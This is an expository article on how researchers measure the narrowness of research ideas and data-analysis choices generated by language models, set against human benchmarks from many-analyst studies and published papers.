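# Narrow diversity of research ideas and analysis plans generated by language models

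## What counts as narrow, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Researchers use these models to suggest what to study and, increasingly, to write and run data analyses. Each suggestion or analysis can be sound even when the whole collection a model produces covers only a small part of what human researchers would have tried. Researchers who study the diversity of model output try to measure how small that part is.

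Suppose a researcher sends one model the same request a thousand times: propose a new study of how immigration affects support for the welfare state. The answers will differ, because generation is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, the software draws one piece according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. One complete answer is a *sample*. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance enters. If option *i* has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

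$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If two options have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 2, and about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the model picks the most likely piece of text almost every time, so a thousand answers to the same prompt would be nearly identical. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had models carry out about 5,000 data analyses at temperature 1.0 so that randomness would add variety.

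A thousand answers can differ in every sentence and still contain only a few dozen ideas. To measure the diversity of those ideas, a researcher has to decide when two answers count as the same and then how to summarize the full set as a number.

### Measures for ideas

One family of measures starts from *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two such lists, *u* and *v*, by the angle between them:

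$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and cosine distance is 1 minus it. The average distance over all pairs in a set of *n* ideas gives the *mean pairwise distance*:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(u_i,u_j)\bigr)$$

A *duplicate threshold* turns the same similarities into a count. The researcher picks a cutoff, say 0.8, goes through the ideas in order, and keeps an idea only if its similarity to every idea already kept is below the cutoff. The number kept is the number of distinct ideas. That number grows with the number of samples, so counts from two sources are comparable only if both have the same number of samples.

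The other family sorts ideas into categories and looks at the shares. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, use three such measures. *Normalized entropy* runs from 0, when all ideas fall in one category, to 1, when they spread evenly over every category in the set *A*:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(P) = -\frac{1}{\log_2 |A|} \sum_{c \in A} P(c)\,\log_2 P(c)$$

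*Total variation distance* compares two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c \in A} |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

*Total variation distance* is the fraction of ideas that would have to change category for the two sets to match. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* also measures how far apart two sets of category shares are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no category in common. To get comparable ideas, Chen and colleagues took 11,683 published papers, identified the four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each, and asked models for a new idea based on the earlier papers' titles and abstracts. Another model then labeled every idea, human or machine, with one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. On motivations, the human ideas had a normalized entropy of 0.926, and the nine main models scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Even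 the model closest to the human shares had a total variation distance of 0.348, so over a third of its ideas would have to change category to match them.

Only the entropy figure measures narrowness. Suppose human ideas fall into four categories with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and a model's ideas have the same shares in reverse order. The entropies are identical because the model's ideas are just as varied, but the total variation distance is 0.40 because the most common categories are different.

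A small example shows that even measures of variety can disagree. Take two sets of ten ideas and a scheme of four categories. Set A has seven ideas in one category and one in each of the others. Set B has five ideas in each of two categories and none elsewhere. For set A, the normalized entropy is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.515 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 3.322}{\log_2 4} = \frac{1.36}{2} = 0.68$$

For set B it is 1/2 = 0.50, so A looks more diverse. Another measure, the *effective number*, is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, and it equals the number of categories when all of them are equally full. Set A gets 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.92 and set B gets 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2.00, so B is slightly more diverse by this measure.

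The table adds the other measures and an imaginary human set for comparison. Cosine similarity is assumed to be 0.9 between ideas in the same category and 0.6 between ideas in different categories.

| Measure | Set A (7, 1, 1, 1) | Set B (5, 5, 0, 0) | Human set (3, 3, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas at a threshold of 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Effective number of categories | 1.92 | 2.00 | 3.85 |
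| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.260 | 0.267 | 0.347 |
| Total variation distance from the human set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The measures disagree because of the three lone ideas in set A. Squaring shrinks each one's share from 0.1 to 0.01, so they hardly affect the effective number, but they supply 1.00 of the 1.36 bits of entropy. Which measure fits depends on the concern. If the hope is that a model will occasionally produce an unusual lead, it matters whether the rare categories contain any ideas, and set A matches the humans on the count of distinct ideas. The sum of squared shares is the chance that two independent draws fall in the same category, so it suits the concern that two labs using the same model will end up with the same project.

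### Measures for analyses

In data analysis, a *fork* is a point where an analyst has two or more defensible options, such as which control variables to include or what to do with extreme values. An *analysis path* is a complete set of choices, one at each fork, and the *multiverse* is the set of all defensible paths for one question and dataset. Each fork multiplies the number of paths, so ten forks with two options each make 1,024 paths.

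The effective number of options at a fork measures how much analysts split. If 90% of them choose one option and 10% another, the effective number is 1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, even though two options are in use. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), a system for mapping the choices in large collections of analyses, uses this measure to separate contested forks from those where all but a few outliers agree. In its pool of 223 analyses of one dataset, 17 forks had more than 1.5 effective options and were reached by at least a quarter of the analyses.

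The spread of the numerical results is a separate quantity. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, write the estimate of analyst *j* as

$$X_j = e_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is ordinary sampling error, the accident of which data happened to come in, and $e_j$ is the value toward which that analyst's path would lead with unlimited data. If every analyst took the same path, all the $e_j$ would be equal. They define the *nonstandard error* as the interquartile range (IQR) of the estimates, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

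$$\text{NSE} = Q_{0.75}(x) - Q_{0.25}(x)$$

The study used the IQR rather than the standard deviation because outliers distort the IQR less. One of the quantities its 164 teams estimated was the average yearly change in the efficiency of a futures market. The median answer was −1.1%. One team reported +74,491%, which raised the mean to 446.3% and the standard deviation to 5,817.5%, while the IQR stayed at 6.7 percentage points.

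How much analysts' paths vary does not determine how much their results vary. A hundred analysts might agree at nine of ten two-way forks and split evenly at the tenth, where one option gives an estimate of −5% and the other +5%. They would use only two of 1,024 possible paths, but the IQR of their estimates would be ten percentage points. Another hundred might each take a different path through forks that hardly affect the estimate, and their IQR would be close to zero. So evidence that AI analysts take few paths does not show that their results agree. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a pilot that repeated the design of the 164-team study with AI agents, found nonstandard errors among them too.

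### Why a human benchmark is needed

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. A normalized entropy of 0.6 might mean that a model keeps proposing the same few kinds of study when many are possible, or that the topic allows only a few. Similarly, every sample may take the same option at a fork because that option is the right one. Human researchers' work on the same task shows how much variety the task allows. For ideas, published papers can serve as the comparison. For analyses, the comparison comes from *many-analyst studies*, in which independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data.

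In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

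Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, looked for the source of such differences. They had 73 teams use a large international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams submitted 1,261 statistical models, no two of them identical. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. The organizers then coded the decisions behind every model and kept the 107 that at least three teams had made. The design components they identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results.

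Part of that spread may come from the question itself. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data offered more than one measure of immigration and six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, replied that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. The two points are compatible, and together they imply that a fair comparison must give a model the same wording the humans had, including its vagueness. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the exact quantity that their AI analysts had to estimate, so that disagreements would reflect method alone. Any comparison of their soccer results with those of the 29 human teams has to account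 for this.

The 164 teams of Menkveld and colleagues analyzed 720 million trade records from 17 years of trading in a European stock index future. For market efficiency, the teams' median reported standard error was 2.5%. Sampling error of that size alone would produce an IQR of about 3.4 points, half the 6.7 points observed. The spread was smaller for questions that involve fewer decisions, such as the trend in clients' share of trading volume. It also shrank by 47.2% over four stages in which teams received comments from reviewers and saw the five best-rated papers. (The limited convergence among the AI agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* seems to have come from imitating such exemplars.) Independent samples from a model do not influence one another, so they should be compared with the teams' first-stage results.

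Each of the three studies examined a single dataset, and their organizers may have picked questions that were unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, *Nature*, April 2026) addressed this with a stratified random sample of 100 studies from 2009 to 2018. At least five analysts reexamined one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses by 457 people. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. The analysts unanimously supported the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

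The effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Of the individual estimates, 34% fell within 0.05 of the original on the scale of Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. The match with the earlier 34% is a coincidence. These figures may understate how much analysts would differ on their own, because all of them had the original paper and could draw on its method. With about five analysts per claim, the study also gives little information about the full range of possible analyses of any one dataset. Still, its breadth makes it hard to dismiss the earlier studies as unusual cases.

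### Limits of the measures

Embeddings reflect a text's topic and wording as well as its idea. In Chen and colleagues' data, ideas that two different models produced from the same earlier papers had an average cosine similarity of 0.83. The human idea had a similarity of 0.72 with one model's ideas and 0.78 with the other's. All three figures are high, as expected for texts on the same narrow subject, and the finding rests on a difference of only 0.05 to 0.11. Style could account for some of that difference, although the researchers reduced this risk by having a model rewrite the human ideas as short proposals too. Similarities also depend on the program that computes the embeddings, so 0.8 in one study need not mean the same as 0.8 in another.

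Any threshold is arbitrary, and changing it can change the result. When Aczel and colleagues widened the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.20 in their own data, the share of matching estimates rose from 34% to 57%. When they required only a majority of analysts to agree, instead of all of them, the share of robust claims rose from 34% to 80%. A count of distinct ideas is likewise more informative when reported with the counts at stricter and looser duplicate thresholds.

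Category schemes have a similar weakness. Set B in the example above scores 0.50 because two of the scheme's categories contain none of the set's ideas. Without those two categories, the same ten ideas would score 1. Labels also hide differences within a category, and an idea that combines two approaches is counted under only one primary label.

How diverse analyses appear depends on the list used to classify their choices. Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' choices into a fixed list. Balaji and colleagues report that for 207 of the soccer analyses, the list had 21 slots, and 33% of the 1,120 recorded decisions fit none of them. A measure based on such a list can make analysts look more alike than they were. Building the list from the analyses themselves carries the opposite risk, because nearly every decision is worded differently and paraphrases can be mistaken for disagreement.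 Balaji and colleagues therefore treat two descriptions as one option if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged, and keep them apart when in doubt. The list may also depend on who makes it. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran its procedure once per paper, so it did not measure how much its list of choices would change with different agents.

Measured diversity also depends on whether the researcher reads the code or only the written report. When Balaji and colleagues checked reports against code, the AI reports included about 64% of the decisions and the human reports about 53%. A comparison based only on reports would miss decisions in both groups, and a larger share of the human ones.

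## How many different ideas does a model produce when sampled thousands of times?

In the best-known measurement, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, about 200 of 4,000 generated ideas were distinct. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) were building a system to compete with expert researchers in natural language processing. They expected only a small fraction of a model's ideas to be good, so they planned to generate very many and have a ranking program pick the best. This works only while further samples keep producing new ideas.

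They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. They asked it for new prompting methods (ways of wording instructions to a language model) on seven topics, including reducing social bias and solving mathematical problems. For each topic they collected 4,000 short "seed ideas", each with a problem, a proposed method and an experiment plan. To encourage variety, half of the time they included in the prompt ten papers drawn at random from the 20 most relevant. They also listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model to avoid repeating them.

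To find duplicates, the researchers compared each idea with all earlier ones on the same topic, using embeddings from a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They set the similarity cutoff at 0.8 after inspecting pairs by hand. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off. Only about 5% of the ideas were not duplicates.

### Why the total levels off

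Suppose a model can produce *N* ideas and each is equally likely. The chance that one sample misses a particular idea is 1 − 1/*N*, and the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is that number to the power *n*. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

$$E(n) = N\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

With *N* = 200, the first 200 samples yield about 127 distinct ideas. After 1,000 samples the total is about 199, and the next 3,000 add one more. New ideas appear more slowly over time because later samples mostly repeat earlier ones.

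Real models do not give all ideas the same probability. If idea *i* has probability $p_i$, the expected number becomes

$$E(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

A second, hypothetical model has 100 common ideas that share 97.5% of the probability and 10,000 rare ones that share the other 2.5%. The table compares the two models.

| Samples drawn | Distinct ideas, 200 equally likely | Distinct ideas, 100 common and 10,000 rare |
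|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 125 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 1,052 |

Both models produce 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 samples. The first has no more to produce, but the second has produced only 1% of its rare ideas, and about one sample in 40 still yields a new one. That rate is slow enough that a researcher who stopped at 4,000 samples could easily conclude the second model had also run out of new ideas.

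The number of ideas that have come up exactly once helps to tell these cases apart. Dividing it by the number of samples gives an estimate of the chance that the next sample will be a new idea. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that this estimate is accurate for large samples, whatever the probabilities of the individual ideas. After 4,000 samples, the first model would have produced almost no ideas exactly once. The second would have produced about 99, which gives the correct rate of 2.5%.

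Ideas seen once or twice also give a rough minimum for the total. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used a formula from ecology to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed:

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1(f_1 - 1)}{2(f_2 + 1)}$$

Here *S* is the number of distinct items seen, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. With 200 distinct ideas, 99 of them seen once and one seen twice, the estimate is about 2,600. That is far below the true total of 10,100 but high enough to rule out a total of 200. The 2024 result only counts distinct ideas, so it does not show how many more Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have produced.

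### Evidence for a long tail

In studies that counted how often each answer recurs, some answers came up much more often than others. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, asked GPT-4 for products that could be sold to college students for under $50. Among about 1,200 ideas pooled from many sessions, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each came up 30 times.

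Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a similar pattern in 2,150 answers from 43 models asked for a metaphor about time. Of these answers, 90.2% compared time to a river, yet there were 144 different comparisons in total. One model answered with lists of metaphors, and without it the total was 78. In a second set from 15 newer models, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. Models can therefore produce rare ideas that are hard to get by asking for one idea at a time.

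In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) found a way to put a lower bound on the very small probability that a model produces a particular research idea, without drawing an enormous number of samples. They tested whether models could arrive at the core ideas of 87 prominent deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. The tested model writes a series of multiple-choice questions, such as which field the idea belongs to, and assigns a probability to every answer. A second model that knows the paper picks the answers. Each picked answer with probability *p* adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to a total, so an answer given a 25% chance adds two bits. The process ends when the first model proposes an idea and a third model judges whether it matches the paper. If only some of the judgments are favorable, more bits are added.

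If a path takes *K* bits in total, a model choosing answers at random with its own probabilities would take that path at least once in $2^K$ attempts on average. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the median was 69.9 bits, or about one attempt in $10^{21}$. Mixing three models lowered it to 55.8 bits, or about one in $6 \times 10^{16}$. The models can produce these ideas, and these chances are lower bounds. The true chances may be much higher because a model can reach the same idea by other paths. A model can also produce good ideas without having a high chance of producing one particular paper's idea.

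### Product ideas and coverage

Sampling looks more productive in research on product ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) used the same under-$50 task to compare models' ideas with a random sample of 200 ideas from 50 MBA students, who had done the task in 2021, before language models were in wide use. No single model matched the students' mean pairwise cosine distance of 0.773. The distance was 0.585 for the original GPT-4 and 0.679 for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

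They then tested whether generating more ideas could make up for the lack of diversity. They measured the distance from each of the 200 human ideas to the closest idea in a pool from GPT-4o. As they enlarged the pool in steps from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of a plateau. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

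This result is consistent with the plateau of 2024, because the two studies measured different things. As a pool grows, the distance from a human idea to the closest idea in the pool can only shrink or stay the same. Even a model that kept producing variations on a few products would get closer to some human ideas. How fast the distance shrinks is more informative, and here the rate was modest. An average distance of 0.478 means a similarity of 0.522. In the examples given by Meincke and colleagues, a wristband that charges phones and a storage belt have a similarity of 0.55. So at 1,000 ideas, the typical human idea still had nothing in the pool that most people would call the same product. As a crude extrapolation, if every further tenfold increase brought the same gain of 0.068, the average similarity would reach 0.8 only after more than ten million ideas.

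Terwiesch and colleagues describe the coverage as approaching human level. Whether it does depends on how closely a second group of students would have matched the first group's ideas. That group might also have missed many of them, because the first group's ideas were so spread out.

The request for product ideas also left more room for variety than the request for research ideas, whether a person or a model was answering. A cheap product for students can meet almost any everyday need, from laundry to back pain, while every idea in the 2024 count had to be a prompting method for one stated purpose.

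### How much the count depends on the method

Meincke and colleagues had a newer version of GPT-4 produce about 1,200 product ideas in one session. Also using a cutoff of 0.8, they found that only 13.8% were repeats. From a close approximation of the formula for equally likely ideas, they estimated that the model could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas. A prompt that made the model draft and revise its list raised the estimate to 4,700. A supply of 3,700 would yield about 2,450 distinct ideas in 4,000 samples, twelve times as many as Si and colleagues found. The laundry hamper came up too often for the ideas to have been equally likely, so 3,700 is probably too low.

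Some of this difference is due to the task, and some may be due to the model. The two studies also used different embedding programs, which Meincke and colleagues warn can change the results dramatically.

The cutoff can also mistake different ideas for duplicates. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% of them had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Their answers were mostly short and they used yet another embedding program, so the rate for research proposals may be much lower. Even a low rate matters when a program compares each new idea with thousands of earlier ones. Suppose that all 4,000 ideas were different, but that any two had a probability *q* of exceeding the cutoff by accident. If such accidents were independent, the expected number of survivors would be

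$$\sum_{k=0}^{3999} (1-q)^k = \frac{1 - (1-q)^{4000}}{q}$$

This is the formula for equally likely ideas with *N* = 1/*q*. If *q* were 0.5%, 200 ideas would remain, the same number as if the model could produce only 200. In practice, accidental matches would concentrate among ideas with similar wording, so more would remain. Still, a plateau in a count based on embeddings is weak evidence of repetition unless someone has read the matched ideas to check them.

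The examples that Si and colleagues published suggest that the cutoff also counts some near-duplicates as different ideas. Two methods with a similarity of 0.81 both split a question into nested parts and ask for a confidence estimate at each level. They are close to the same idea, and the cutoff treats them as duplicates. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both have the model consider several answers at once and derive its uncertainty from them, but the cutoff treats them as different because their similarity is 0.77. *FlowPIE* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, uses the same embedding program with a cutoff of 0.65, which would merge this pair too. At that cutoff, the 2024 count would have been lower than 200.

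The third choice is whether the model can see its earlier ideas. Si and colleagues showed the model the titles of its earlier ideas, so their samples were not independent and the formulas above apply only loosely. Seeing the titles probably raised the number of different ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write each product idea in a separate session, the mean pairwise distance between ideas was 0.452, compared with 0.679 when it wrote them in batches of 100. A model that can't see its earlier ideas tends to repeat its most probable ones.

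### Newer models and human comparisons

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 4,000-idea count with a model from 2025 or 2026. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still cites the figure of 200. The nearest evidence concerns diversity in smaller samples. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which 12 frontier models read a paper and proposed hypotheses to extend it. Their proposals were so similar that using several models added little compared with sampling one of them repeatedly. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on creative tasks such as writing slogans. With neutral prompts, the models' responses were less diverse than human responses in all nine combinations of model and task.

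There is also no human curve for the same task. Si and colleagues recruited 49 experts who wrote one idea each, spread over seven topics, so we don't know how soon 4,000 human proposals on one topic would begin to repeat. People would certainly repeat one another to some extent. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites an experiment in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional AI essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew.

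The 2024 count may also understate what other models of the time could do. Terwiesch and colleagues tested the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its product ideas had a mean pairwise distance of 0.682. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, was two months older and reached 0.756. Newer models did not always produce more varied ideas. The lowest score, 0.495, came from o3-mini, released in January 2025, which proposed a disproportionate number of desk organizers.

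## How do model ideas differ from those of human researchers?

Ideas from a language model can compete with those of researchers when judged one at a time. In *Can large language models generate novel scientific ideas?* (2026), for example, ideas from a system built for astronomy matched or exceeded human ideas in originality and feasibility on several topics. Such ratings do not measure whether a model's ideas, taken together, cover the same range as researchers' ideas, but three large comparisons from 2026 examined this. One measured how varied 219,655 ideas in twelve fields were and how far they differed from the papers that prompted them. Chen and colleagues compared the kinds of study that models and researchers propose. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models and researchers predict no effect.

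### Spread, and distance from earlier work

The twelve-field comparison grouped papers into areas by their reference lists, because papers on related problems tend to cite the same earlier work. It drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from 155 areas, including lithium-ion batteries and forest governance. It then gave the titles and abstracts in each set to five *agent frameworks*, programs that take a model through a series of steps. The simplest framework asked once for an idea. The other four had the model revise its idea over several rounds, develop a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, simulate a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, or run a tournament of competing hypotheses. Four fairly small open-weight models produced about 99% of the ideas, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the rest from a sample of the sets.

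The researchers compared the AI ideas with published human papers from the same areas. To reduce differences in style, they had a model extract the research question and method from each idea and paper, then embedded the extracts. Within an area, the mean pairwise cosine distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the papers. The AI ideas were closer together in eleven of the twelve fields, with gaps from 0.023 in physics to 0.047 in engineering. In mathematics, the AI ideas were more spread out than the papers by 0.008, which was not statistically significant.

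The gap is consistent, but it amounts to only 7.5% of the human value. That percentage says little about how often ideas repeat. Imagine a model with just eleven ideas for an area, all equally likely. Let different ideas lie as far apart as human papers do, and let two wordings of the same idea have a distance of 0.1. Two samples would contain the same idea one time in eleven, so the mean distance would be

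$$\frac{1}{11} \times 0.1 + \frac{10}{11} \times 0.599 = 0.554$$

This is the value the researchers observed. A mean distance 7.5% below the human one could therefore reflect either a slight narrowing everywhere or very heavy repetition. Heavy repetition is unlikely because there were 20 different sets of papers for each area in each year studied, and ideas based on different papers will usually differ. But some of the measured variety therefore came from the papers and not from the model, so repeated answers to a single prompt would probably be less varied.

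Combining several systems may also have made the AI ideas look more varied. As a check, the researchers measured how far ideas lay from the average embedding of their area. The mean distance was 0.362 for human papers and 0.340 for all AI ideas combined, but only 0.319 to 0.338 for the individual frameworks. A researcher who uses one system may therefore get a narrower set of ideas than the combined figure suggests. GPT-5.4, the only commercial model in the comparison, had the lowest mean, 0.303, although its sample of ideas was much smaller.

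AI and human ideas differed more clearly in how far they moved from their starting papers. The researchers compared the AI ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the same five starting papers. The AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers in every field. Their mean distance from the center of the five papers was 0.322, which is 21% less than the 0.410 for the human papers.

Part of this gap comes from the task. The models were instructed to build on the five papers, and in one framework to keep the first of them as the "focal point". A human paper qualified as a follow-up even if it cited one of the five only for a dataset or in passing, so its idea may have come from elsewhere. Access to other literature also mattered, since the framework that could not search for more papers stayed closest to the original five.

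### Later topics and citations

The same researchers tested how well the ideas matched where each field went next. For every field, they listed the most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year's papers and measured what share the ideas covered. Human follow-up papers covered 39.1%. Ideas from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, covered 36.3%, and those from Google's Gemma-4-31B covered 25.9%. The gap was smallest in economics, at 3.9 percentage points, and largest in medicine, at 14.1. The models may have had an advantage, because their training data could include papers from that year. But a set of similar ideas will cover fewer keywords than a varied set even if every idea is on a popular topic, so this result partly repeats the finding about spread.

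The citation result is weaker. An idea that nobody has carried out has no citations, so the researchers averaged the citation scores of the 20 most similar earlier papers in the area. The AI ideas scored 0.387, which is 21.3% lower than the 0.492 for the human follow-up papers. Mathematics was again the exception, with no significant difference.

This number is unreliable for several reasons. The study scored human papers on their own citations but gave AI ideas the scores of their neighbors. Among human papers, the average score of a paper's neighbors had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with the paper's own score. The gap also depends on how the scores are averaged, since the five frameworks taken separately had means between 0.411 and 0.427, which is 13% to 16% below the human figure. GPT-5.4's ideas scored slightly higher than the matching human papers, at 0.472 against 0.464. An average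 paper for its area and year scores zero under the study's formula, so even the AI ideas were close to papers with more citations than usual.

### Connecting instead of replacing

Ideas from different systems can address the same problem under different names and with different techniques. In the twelve-field comparison, Gemma received five papers on machine learning for *graphs*, networks of points and links. The five frameworks returned PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. All five proposals address how to carry information between distant points, which was already the subject of one of the papers. Four of the proposals build on polynomial functions, which also come from the papers.

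Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question absent from their five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. The study did not apply the same test to the human follow-up papers, and most human research also applies new methods to existing questions, so it is unclear whether 10.5% is unusually low.

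Chen and colleagues compare the kinds of idea that models propose with those of human researchers. They sort ideas into seven kinds of motivation (the gap that an idea responds to) and seven kinds of method. They derived these categories from advice that American funding agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, give on research proposals, then refined them on 150 papers. The tables explain the categories with invented examples about programs that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and give the shares for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the nine main models.

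| Motivation | Example | Share of the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle or contradiction | Programs trained on more images sometimes make more errors. | 3.3% |
| Missing explanation | Nobody knows which parts of an image a program relies on. | 26.2% |
| Mismatch of scope | Developers trained the programs on adults, but hospitals want to use them on infants. | 2.6% |
| Missing evidence | No common set of test images exists for comparing programs. | 4.7% |
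| Bridge | Experts on images and experts on blood tests work separately and could combine their methods. | 52.2% |
| Failure or risk | Programs often miss pneumonia in patients with pacemakers. | 9.5% |
| Limited resources | Radiologists have too little time to label images. | 1.6% |

| Method | Example | Share of the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Unify methods for images and blood tests in one framework. | 22.5% |
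| Wider scope | Adapt a program to the blurred images from portable scanners. | 6.7% |
| Greater reliability | Train a program to pass doubtful cases to a doctor. | 8.3% |
| Formal derivation | Prove how the error rate must fall as the number of images grows. | 1.9% |
| Measurement | Compare ten programs at fifty hospitals. | 22.8% |
| Artifact or system | Build a scanner with a detection program inside. | 33.1% |
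| Optimization or search | Find the smallest set of images that is enough for training. | 4.6% |

Connecting separate lines of work, or bridging, was the motivation for 12.1% of human ideas, which is enough to show that it is a normal way to find a research problem. The nine models did it four or five times as often, in 47.1 to 64.2% of their ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5 to 38.7% of model ideas.

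This habit accounts for most of the distance between models and humans. The total variation distance adds up a model's surpluses, the amounts by which its share of a category exceeds the human share. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash's motivations, the distance is 40 percentage points. Bridges make up 52.2% of its motivations and 12.1% of the human ones, a surplus of about 40 points, so it overuses practically no other kind of motivation. For its methods, the distance is 24.6 points, of which the surplus of synthesis makes up 17.4.

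The gap between models and humans was much greater in machine learning than in the natural sciences. In papers from three machine-learning conferences, 14.0% of human ideas had a bridge as their motivation, compared with 58.7 to 82.3% of the models' ideas. For papers from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences, the figures were 10.2% and 24.3 to 54.2%. Synthesis was the method of 6.6% of human ideas and 35.5 to 59.9% of model ideas in machine learning, compared with 3.4% and 8.8 to 19.5% in *Nature Communications*. The overall ranges therefore average rather different results from the two groups of papers, and Chen and colleagues caution that the pattern may differ again in fields such as the social sciences and the humanities.

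Chen and colleagues looked more closely at the human ideas and those from two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B. They had another model reduce each idea to one sentence without the technical subject matter, then recorded the sentence's main verb.

| Main verb | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Unify | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Replace | 9.13% | 0.92% |
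| Decouple | 2.33% | 0.21% |

An idea built on *replace* replaces one part of an existing method, such as the step of an X-ray program that fails on blurred images, with something better. An idea built on *decouple* separates two things that earlier work treated as one. For example, a program might have learned to recognize pneumonia and to judge image quality in a single step, so that it mistakes poor image quality for a sign of disease. Both kinds of idea require a specific diagnosis of what is wrong with an existing method, whereas a proposal to integrate two methods can be made without one.

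Models also proposed certain subjects more often than humans did. The two models supplied two thirds of the ideas but 95.0% of the 317 mentions of *multi-omics integration*, the combination of several kinds of molecular data such as genes and proteins. Humans favored narrower subjects, such as how molecules bind to each other or how a language model divides text into pieces.

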